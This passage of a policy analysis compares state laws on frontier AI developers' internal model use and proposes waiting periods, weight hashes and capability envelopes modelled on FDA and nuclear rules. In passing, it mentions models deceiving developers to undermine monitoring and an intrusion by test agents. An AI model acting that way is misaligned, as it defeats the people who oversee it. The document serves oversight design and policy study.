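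The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it gives no guidance on whether the test is how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on the results. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff, which would probably count. A model that ten researchers use to run thousands of experiments is harder to classify, since few people have access but the model does a lot of work. In practice, each company can choose an interpretation and defend it if the state objects.

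This ambiguity matters less than it might because the word applies only to the review before use. The framework and the reports to the state must both address risks from any internal use, so a company can't avoid those duties by describing its use as light.

### Confidential summaries

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. Kwon and Casper call them quarterly, but a developer can set a different schedule without the office's agreement, and the law doesn't define "reasonable".

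The office accepts summaries and incident reports through a confidential channel, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law doesn't require the state to publish how many it has received. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has filed or what schedule it chose unless the company says so.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

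A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model. Before serious harm occurs, an incident qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, and the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

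The Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's text makes this plausible, since the intrusion injured nobody and agents that discussed their plans openly were arguably not deceiving OpenAI. A month later, OpenAI called for the law to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

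Employees may be the state's best source on incidents that a company doesn't have to report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation.

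These protections extend to reports about general-purpose models below the compute threshold, which could include a small model built for AI research. But they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who just uses the internal model and notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

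### What New York and Illinois add

New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to a license, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models, and the law sets out no grounds for refusing a statement. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

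New York also requires faster incident reports, within 72 hours of when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer can submit the quarterly summaries on a different schedule only if the new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. The law has no whistleblower provisions. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer could keep an internal model outside the law by doing all work on it in other places.

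The New York office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. It could probably define "extensively" or ask for test results along with the summaries. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53. The state's technology department must recommend updates to some definitions every year, but "extensively" isn't one of them, and only the legislature can adopt the updates.

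Illinois combines features of the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027 and publish frameworks from January 2028. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and its wording suggests that a developer needs the state emergency agency's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries.

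Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's whistleblower rules as stronger than California's, citing an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates. California's SB 53 already contains that process. A clearer difference is that Illinois also protects employees who report directly to the state's emergency agency.

### Whether the Illinois audits cover internal use

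From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July 2026 that neither California nor New York required an audit, though California adopted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment".

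The Illinois audits cover internal use. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that requires developers to manage risks from internal use, conduct a review before extensive internal use, and send summaries to the state. The auditor must get all reasonably necessary materials. According to Wilson Sonsini, these include unredacted versions of documents the company has published, though the company may impose security and confidentiality rules. An auditor could therefore establish whether a developer reviewed a model before giving it to staff.

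But the audit won't establish whether the model was safe to use. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and doesn't evaluate how capable the model is or whether its safeguards are adequate. It also warns that some existing frameworks contain commitments too vague to verify, such as a statement that the company "may" seek expert advice. Incident reporting is in a different section of the law, so the audit wouldn't directly cover whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline.

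The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If an auditor found that a company had skipped its own review of an internal model, the public might learn of it, but perhaps not until a year after staff began using the model.

### A model assessed in January and retrained through February

Kwon and Casper's example of a constantly changing internal model shows how little a state might learn in time. Suppose a large developer in California assesses a new model on January 15, 2027, finds the risk acceptable and gives it to all its researchers. The company retrains the model every day in February and connects it to new tools. It never releases the model, and it sends its summaries at the end of each quarter.

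| Date in 2027 | Inside the company | What California receives |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | The company finishes its assessment and opens the model to researchers | Nothing |
| February 1–28 | The company retrains the model 28 times | Nothing, unless there is a critical safety incident or an employee comes forward |
| March 31 | Researchers use the February 28 version | A summary of any assessment of internal-use risk |

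The summary arrives 75 days after the assessment and 31 days after the last retraining. If the company hasn't repeated its assessment, the summary describes a version that researchers no longer use. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule, the state would not receive the summary until June 30, 166 days after the assessment.

The summary may also lack detail, because SB 53 doesn't require it to include test scores, the number of copies running, the tools the model can use or a list of changes since January. The law gives the office no express power to demand the underlying evaluation, so an official who doubted the summary could ask for more information but couldn't require it.

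Kwon and Casper attribute the lack of notice in February to the company's freedom to decide which changes are substantial. The law leaves a wider gap for a model that stays inside the company. The criteria for a substantial change determine when a company must publish a new transparency report, which it owes only when it makes a model available to a third party. The company could therefore admit that the March model was substantially different and still not have to tell the state before its next summary. It would have to repeat its own assessment after each major change only if its framework promised that.

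New York's deadlines would produce a similar result, although the office could refuse a six-month schedule or issue a rule requiring notice of major changes. If the example took place in 2028, an Illinois auditor could compare the company's records with its framework and find that the company had broken a promise to reassess. That finding could help the state punish the company or improve later conduct, but it would come too late to affect the use of the February versions.

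### Enforcement so far, and the federal challenge

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against deception and sabotage that the company hadn't put in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

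The dispute concerned a released model, so the Midas Project could make its case by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report published with the release. An outsider would have no such report for an internal model, so probably only an employee or an auditor could raise the same argument over wording.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and there appears to be no public case so far. The lawyers Hirst and Hossain report that Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. Such staff could help considerably in cases about internal use, where the evidence would be mostly logs and test records.

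The Trump administration wants a comprehensive federal law to replace differing state rules. Congress hasn't passed one, so the state laws remain in force for now. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A defense contract that required secrecy about an internal model might override a duty to report on it. All three states let developers meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if the state has approved that rule as a substitute.

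### Whether disclosure should come before licensing

The case for starting with disclosure is that the states don't yet know enough to license AI models. An expert report that influenced SB 53 strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A license needs a standard for approval, and the NYU Stern center notes that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. Officials who had read several years of summaries would know better what to ask an applicant. The center also expects the Illinois law to help create the auditors and methods that a stricter system would need.

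Kwon and Casper object that neither California nor New York has a way to check what companies tell it. A summary leaves out the evaluation data, the methods and the raw incident logs, so officials have to accept the company's description of its own model. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. A summary may reveal such a use, but it doesn't restrict it.

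The summaries bind companies to some extent, because all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company would break the law if it knowingly told the state it had contained a dangerous internal model when it hadn't. This gives its lawyers a reason to check the facts before filing, even if officials can't. But someone still has to discover the lie, so the Illinois audits and the whistleblower rules are more important than the summaries.

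The argument for disclosure first also depends on lawmakers seeing what companies disclose. California's law is poorly designed for this. The state's emergency office must publish an annual report from 2027, but only on critical safety incidents. Officials may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature and the governor, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. Legislators could therefore spend years waiting for evidence that stays in a confidential file. Even the incident reports they receive may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

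New York's office can share the summaries with other government bodies, and its annual report can cover anything relevant to frontier model safety and recommend changes to the law. That makes New York's law a better preparation for licensing, but a slow one, because the first annual report isn't due until 2028. The first from Illinois is due in 2029.

### The four tests

| Test | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
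|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage before internal use | Yes, through the developer's own framework | Yes, plus a disclosure statement | Yes, with disclosure from 2027 and frameworks from 2028 |
| Visibility | Unverified summaries and reports of serious incidents | The same, plus a list of developers and power to require more | The same as California, plus a list of developers and annual audits |
| Timing | No state decision; the developer can set its own summary schedule | No state decision; the office must agree to a different schedule | No state decision; audits come once a year |
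| Power to stop internal use | None | None | None |

The laws cover internal use even if the model is never released, but their penalties give the states little leverage, because a company could pay them and keep using a valuable model. California can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations.

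New York could improve the timing of its oversight without a new law. Its office could probably require a developer to give notice when it begins extensive internal use and after each major change, because both would be reporting requirements. Requiring the developer to wait for approval would go well beyond the rulemaking power the legislature gave the office.

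## Approving a model that keeps changing: checkpoints and waiting periods

A rule that requires notice or a new approval after each major change has to define a major change. An authority approves the tested version of a model, and that approval means little once the company is using a different one. This is less of a problem with a released model, because customers build software on it and complain if its behavior shifts. Inside the company, few people need a stable version and many want the newest one.

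A model can change after a test in at least five ways. The developer may train it further, which produces a new checkpoint. It may fine-tune copies for separate jobs, turning one approved model into a dozen variants. It can connect the model to new tools, such as the system that launches training runs. It can give the model more computation for each task, by letting it work longer or running many copies at once. Some systems also learn during use, by saving notes to consult later or, in some designs, by adjusting their own weights. Kwon and Casper add that several models working together may behave in ways that none of them does alone.

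New tools, extra computation and saved notes can make a system far more capable without changing its weights. An inspector who only compared the weights with the approved copy would find no difference.

### Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability partly with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

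Anthropic had also given the newer checkpoint to its partners. Both versions had the same name, so if a regulator had approved "Claude Mythos Preview" in April, a developer could have argued that the approval still applied in May.

The success rate doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the model improved. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing success rates in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much in roughly 37 of every 100 comparisons. With 30 attempts each and the same proportions, the p-value would fall to about 0.04, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a difference. But more attempts are expensive, since the institute's chart of the results extends to 100 million tokens.

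*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint also completed the institute's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.21. A real improvement is still a more likely explanation than chance, since developers keep training models to improve them. But a regulator that wanted to withdraw an approval over a developer's objections would need stronger evidence.

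### How small changes add up

Suppose a law required a new approval whenever a change raised a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by at least two points. At today's pace of about 15 points a year, a developer that updated its model every week would gain about 0.3 points each time, well below the threshold. After five months, the model would have gained about six points, three times the threshold, and no update would have required a new approval.

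The remedy is to compare each version with the last one the regulator approved, rather than with the previous version. In the example, the seventh weekly update would then cross the limit. Variants are harder to deal with, because a developer could make ten specialized copies of an approved model that are each slightly under the limit but together do most of a research team's work. To see the combined effect, the regulator would have to test the whole group as the company uses it.

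### When an approval should lapse

According to Kwon and Casper, the European code of practice requires a developer to update its report on a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its earlier case for the model's safety. The code's examples include access to additional tools and increased computation during use, so the rule can apply to changes that leave the weights alone. But the developer decides which changes are material, and it can judge each one separately.

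An approval could expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, whether or not the developer had changed the model. Nobody would have to judge which changes need a new review, and the rule would be easy to enforce. But a model can improve much more in 90 days when research speeds up, so the rule would let more improvement go unreviewed just when a regulator would want tighter control. It would also make developers repeat the review of models that hadn't changed.

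A rule based on measured capability tracks what worries regulators, if the measurement is good enough. Suppose an approval lapsed whenever a model succeeded in at least three more attempts out of ten than before. An unchanged model with a true success rate of 45 percent would lose its approval about 13 percent of the time when retested. The rule could also miss a real improvement. And a test stops detecting improvement once models pass it almost every time. The Decoder reports that the best models had reached that point in the institute's test environment by May. A regulator would need a supply of harder tests, including some for AI research, and would have to run enough attempts on each.

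The strictest rule would require approval of every checkpoint. Nobody would have to decide whether a change was material, but a company that saved one checkpoint a week would make 52 applications a year for each model in training. METR spent ten business days testing a single version of Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator with that workload would either hold up the company's ordinary work or approve most applications without looking closely.

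### A waiting period for every checkpoint

A waiting period can cover every checkpoint without requiring a decision on each. annawang (2026) proposes one in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, speaking for herself and not her employer. Her central rule is that no checkpoint may be used inside the company "for purposes beyond safety testing" until a set number of calendar days after the developer files its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the auditor can later check whether a model in use is the one whose hash the developer filed, without keeping a copy of the weights.

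The legislature would set the length of the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. annawang expects longer waits to be necessary because more capable models may have problems that short tests don't reveal, such as those involving large groups of agents, very long tasks or systems with memory. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer wait, under which only models at least nine months old could assist AI research.

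The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints, at any stage of training, was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. Developers couldn't avoid review by splitting a large gain into small updates, because the point of comparison would stay fixed until another model had waited. An absolute capability threshold would exempt the many harmless models that developers train. A developer could initially claim that a family wasn't covered, but would face a penalty if that claim proved wrong.

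In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. annawang gives the example of a developer that has just trained a patched model that could counter a harmful model already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

The proposal doesn't set the penalty for wrongly treating a family as exempt, or the number of days for reviewing an emergency permission. It also needs a definition of "substantially more capable", which again requires a way to measure capability. Its central rule depends on time, so the wait ends even if the tests go badly. In the terms used for other laws, this is a duty to notify with a waiting period. A legislature that wanted a license would have to add a power to refuse.

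Lacking that power also gives a fixed wait an advantage, because it delays every covered model by the same amount, whether or not experts agree about the model's safety. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects auditors under commercial pressure to approve models on confusing and disputed grounds.

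### What testers could do in the time

Ten calendar days contain six to eight business days, less than half of the 20 in the European code. miclchen found the same 20-day figure in AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, which says substantially novel systems often need at least that long. A 90-day wait contains more than 60 business days, enough for an examination as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic.

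Ten days would still have been much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. If the company had filed the hash when that review began, staff would have started using the model around March 5 instead of February 24. Testers might have used the extra days to repeat long tasks and look for rare failures, but a small group might still have missed the problems that emerged in wider use.

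A long wait can also keep a safer model out of use. Under a 90-day rule, staff using one of the flawed early versions of Mythos Preview would have had to keep using it for three months after Anthropic trained a better-behaved one, or go back to an older model. The emergency exception probably wouldn't apply to such a routine improvement.

The testers' workload depends on how often the developer files checkpoints as well as on the length of the wait. With weekly checkpoints and a 10-day wait, one or two versions are waiting at any time. With a 90-day wait, there are 12 or 13. A developer that wanted the newest weights could file a hash every day, since filing takes almost no effort, and testers would then have at least ten versions to examine even under the shorter wait. One option annawang mentions is to start the waiting period from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to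 the one the company finally uses. Testers could then concentrate on a few versions, but someone, probably the developer, would have to judge the similarity.

### A developer that keeps training during the wait

The proposal lets the developer keep training a checkpoint during the waiting period. annawang considered blocking the next round of training too, but gave two reasons against it: developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate during the delay and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

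If a company files a checkpoint every Monday under a 10-day rule, staff can use the first on day 10 and the second, filed on day 7, on day 17. Staff therefore work with weights that are between 10 and 17 days old. The table applies the same calculation to longer waits and shows how far the company's newest model could have moved ahead of the one staff are using, in points on the Epoch index.

| Wait | Age of the newest weights staff can use | Lead of the newest model at today's pace | Lead at five times today's pace |
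|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10–17 days | 0.4–0.7 points | 2.1–3.5 points |
| 14 days | 14–21 days | 0.6–0.9 | 2.9–4.3 |
| 60 days | 60–67 days | 2.5–2.8 | 12.3–13.8 |
| 90 days | 90–97 days | 3.7–4.0 | 18.5–19.9 |

The last column probably exaggerates the lead, because it assumes that the company could keep up the faster pace while its researchers used older models. Even so, the company can build a much stronger model during the wait but can't use it.

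A waiting period limits how quickly one model can help build the next, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to use waiting periods for that purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits" on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and announced on November 30 that Anthropic would adopt one of 14 days. During those two weeks, the company won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable.

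The effect may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait, probably because each new generation of models starts helping late and the lost time accumulates. But it is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down, because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind. These numbers depend on a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. The explanation for them is more reliable, and it fits the small leads in the table at today's pace.

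Researchers could also make the older model more useful while they wait by giving it better tools, letting it work longer on each problem or running more copies. The hash would stay the same, so the rule would require no new wait. To cover such changes, the filing would have to describe the whole system, including its tools, permissions and computation limits. If a system adjusts its weights while working, every adjustment produces a new hash. A strict reading of the rule would restart the wait each time, so the company could never use the system. A looser reading would treat the adjustments as permitted training, and the wait would hardly restrict the system.

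#### The line between testing and research

Someone also has to decide which work may continue during a waiting period. annawang allows only safety testing. Anthropic's version exempts alignment, security and safety work, a much wider category. The post on techtrenches.dev objects that the company decides for itself which work is exempt and that outsiders can't see whether it follows its own rule. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic might be able to check, if they could see what researchers asked the model to do. A hash of the weights wouldn't be enough, because researchers can use the same weights for safety tests and for designing training methods.

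OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of use: research in isolated environments, practical work by employees, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This defines when internal use starts, which most laws don't do. But a model can keep changing after it enters practical work, so a review between stages would need to come with a rule about later versions. OpenAI also monitors all internal use that involves tools, which could catch some problems that a review of the weights would miss.

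Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a simpler rule that outsiders could check more easily: developers could use only publicly released models for their own research. He estimates from METR's data that Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about five points between late February and late September 2026. His figure uses Anthropic's version of the index, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but it suggests that his rule would hold researchers back at least as much as a 90-day wait does at today's pace. The rule would also push developers to release models sooner, which brings risks of misuse.

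#### Accidents during the wait

A waiting period would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from testing, because developers could still lawfully train and test models during the wait. A developer with a 90-day wait might run more of these tests, on more checkpoints, than it does now. The auditor would have had a dated list of the models involved, which could have helped OpenAI find the checkpoint it overlooked when it shut the others down. But only rules for the tests themselves, in force from the first day of the wait, could have addressed the cause.

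## Approval within preset limits: medical software, nuclear plants and AI

A regulator can avoid reviewing every new version of a product by deciding in advance which changes need no review. It approves the product with a set of limits, and the company may change the product freely within them. For AI, the limits would form a capability envelope, and a developer could retrain a model or give it new work without new approval as long as the model stayed inside the envelope. American regulators already allow changes within preset limits for medical software and nuclear plants, though in quite different ways.

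The alternative is case-by-case review, in which the company applies again for each significant change, and this can be very slow. Under new hearing rules at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), contested license amendments generally belong to a group of cases that usually follow a 12-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). At today's pace, the best AI models gain about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time.

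### Medical software: a short list of approved changes

A medical device maker normally needs to file a new submission with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a device significantly. This rule suits a hip implant better than software, which the maker may want to retrain whenever new data come in. The FDA therefore lets makers file a predetermined change control plan with the original application. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices on December 3, 2024. The FDA published a newer version in August 2025.

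Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and hospitals are about to buy a new kind of scanner. Following FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its plan would have three parts:

- The Description of Modifications lists each change and the reason for it. Here, the company would retrain the software on images from the new scanner.
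- The Modification Protocol fixes the method and the pass marks. The company might promise to install the retrained version only if it finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in scans it has never seen, from old and new scanners alike.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks. An obvious risk is that the software improves on the new scanner and gets worse on the old one.

If a plan covers several changes, the FDA wants a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to each, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), which discusses a parallel draft for all devices. The FDA Group, a consultancy, adds that the protocol should explain how the maker will inform and train users and how it will monitor the device after an update.

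If the retrained software passes, the company can install it without another submission. If it finds only 93 percent of the strokes, the plan doesn't authorize the update. The company can't lower the pass mark on its own, because the plan is part of the device's marketing authorization, as King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* explains.

The FDA keeps these plans narrow. Under the draft guidance quoted by King & Spalding, a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can verify and validate. Any other change stays under the ordinary rules on new submissions. The FDA Group's summary suggests that a plan is a poor fit for changes that add new patient populations, may need new clinical data, or respond to a safety problem or recall. The final guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission,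 according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

These plans would be hard to transfer to an internal AI model. They begin with an application to market a device, so a company that isn't marketing its model has no reason to file one. They also require the maker to know in advance what it will change and how to tell whether the change worked. That is possible for stroke software, which does one task and for which doctors can establish the right answer for each scan, but a frontier developer can't list what its model will learn over the next two months.

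### Nuclear plants: criteria for any change

The federal nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, gives operators criteria to apply to any change they are considering, rather than requiring a list of future changes. Operators start from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures, the accidents the operator has analyzed and the methods it used to analyze them.

The full rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, has eight criteria. An operator must get a license amendment before making a change that would do any of the following:

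- increase the frequency of an accident in the report, or the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, by more than a minimal amount (two criteria);
- increase the consequences of such an accident or malfunction by more than a minimal amount (two criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
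- depart from a method of analysis that the report relies on, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that purpose.

An operator also needs an amendment for any change that would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the license. It can make changes that don't need an amendment without telling the NRC first.

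The NRC adopted these criteria in 1999. Before that, as NRC (1999) recounts, operators needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". Read strictly, the old test could require approval for even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident. The wording "more than a minimal increase" allows minimal increases without approval, but the operator is the first to decide what counts as minimal.

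The rule covers tests and experiments as well as lasting changes. An operator that wants to run equipment outside the bounds in the safety report, even for a single test, has to apply the same criteria. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to assess its July cyber tests before starting them.

#### Records and inspection

The operator must write down why each change it makes under the rule didn't need a license amendment. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of changes to procedures and of tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation.

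An inspector can therefore read the operator's reasoning and challenge it, though usually after the change. The NRC inspection manual chapter *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) clarifies which changes require a written evaluation and which require approval first. The NRC has also long stationed inspectors at operating plants, where they can see work that the operator has classed as minor.

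The operator can still misjudge whether a change needs approval. The company that ran the San Onofre plant in California decided under this rule that most of the design changes in its new steam generators needed no license amendment. In January 2012, less than a year after one reactor restarted with the new equipment, a tube leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant for good in 2013. A full NRC review, which the company had largely decided it didn't need, might also have missed the design flaw.

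Small changes can also add up. An operator assesses each change against the safety report as updated for earlier changes, so several minimal increases could take a plant some distance from what the NRC originally approved, although the fixed limits in the license would still apply. Comparing each change with a fixed baseline, as suggested for AI checkpoints, would avoid this drift.

#### A license to possess and operate

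An operator needs a license before it possesses or runs a nuclear reactor, whether or not it will sell electricity. A university, for example, needs one for a research reactor that will never have a customer. The rule on changes applies even to an operator whose license allows it to keep nuclear fuel but no longer to run the reactor. The NRC can also stop an operator from using its own plant by suspending the license.

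Licensing possession and use is the part of the nuclear system most worth copying for internal AI models. A developer would need permission to have a model above a certain level of capability, or at least to use it, even if no one outside the company ever did. The risk of theft is a reason to cover possession as well as use. But a license to possess a model would require the developer to predict its capabilities before training ends, and the developer has far weaker grounds for such a prediction than a reactor's builder has for predicting how the reactor will behave.

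### An envelope for an AI model

An AI license could combine the two systems. As in medicine, the developer would propose limits and tests with its application, and the regulator would approve them together with the model. As in nuclear power, the developer could make changes it had not listed in advance if it recorded its reasons. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Part of the license | Example | How an inspector could check it |
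|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | At most 5 points above the last approved version on the Epoch index, with separate ceilings for hacking and AI research | Rerun a sample of the tests |
| Permitted tools and uses | The model may write and run small experiments but may not start large training runs or change its own monitoring | Read permission settings and logs |
| Safeguards | The developer monitors all work with tools and isolates tests from the internet | Try to break through |
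| Testing schedule | Before any new version enters use, and every seven days | Match test dates with the fingerprints of the weights |
| Automatic stop | The company's servers refuse to run a version without a current passing result | Submit a version that should fail |

The automatic stop could be less disruptive for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant. An operator that shuts down a reactor loses its output, but a developer that reaches the ceiling can switch its staff back to the last approved version within minutes. The developer would need an accurate inventory of every copy and variant to make sure the stop applied to all of them.

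Two of the nuclear criteria would transfer particularly well to AI. The first requires approval when a change makes a new type of accident possible. If a model that had always worked alone began to coordinate with hundreds of copies, the developer would have to apply again, even if the model's test scores hadn't changed. The second restricts changes to the method of analysis. Without this restriction, a developer close to the ceiling could stay under it by changing how it tests the model, for instance by allowing fewer attempts at each task or removing the tools that help the model most.

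The nuclear industry's 24-month reporting schedule would be too slow for AI. At today's pace, models would gain about 30 points on the Epoch index in that time, six times the headroom in the example. The developer would need to file each evaluation as soon as it was written, which would take little extra work because the document would already exist.

### How long five points would last

A model gaining 15 points a year would use up 5 points of headroom in about four months (5 / 15 × 365 = 122 days). If research went five times as fast, it would take 24 days.

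The developer couldn't safely use all of that. If it tests a model every seven days and needs three more days to get the results, a model that was just under the ceiling at one test could improve for ten days before anyone knew. The score itself is also uncertain. Engineers face the same problem with reactors, and they set the automatic shutdown to act before the plant reaches its safety limit, which leaves room for delays and instrument errors. For an AI model:

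Usable headroom = total headroom − measurement error − yearly gain × days of delay / 365

The table assumes total headroom of 5 points, a measurement error of 1 point and a delay of ten days.

| Pace of research | Time to gain 5 points | Usable headroom | Time until the developer must stop or renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 122 days | 3.6 points | 87 days |
| Twice as fast | 61 days | 3.2 | 39 days |
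| Five times | 24 days | 1.9 | 9 days |
| Ten times | 12 days | None | None |

At today's pace, the developer would need about four renewals a year, far fewer than the 52 applications needed to review every weekly checkpoint. At five times that pace, it would need about 38 renewals a year, and most of the reduction would be lost.

How long each renewal takes also matters. Models improving at five times today's rate would gain 6.2 points during a 30-day review, which is more than the envelope allows. Even if the developer applied for its next envelope on the first day of the current one, it would reach the limit before the regulator answered and would have to keep using an older version until then. A regulator that wanted to slow research might accept that delay, but one that only wanted to keep track of research would need wider limits or faster reviews, as well as a rule on whether training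 may continue during a review.

The regulator could also widen the preset limits, but a ceiling 20 points above the last approved version would allow more than a year of progress at today's pace without a new decision from the regulator. The arrangement would then be close to an ordinary license with a periodic review.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Physicists can calculate how a reactor will respond to many changes before anyone makes them. Plants also have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. In July 2026, the NRC proposed relying more on this knowledge. Its proposal would let operators use calculated probabilities of core damage and of a large early release of radiation to show that a change adds no more than a minimal risk, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal would also let operators change some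 methods of analysis without approval if they first adopt an acceptable program for checking those methods, Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

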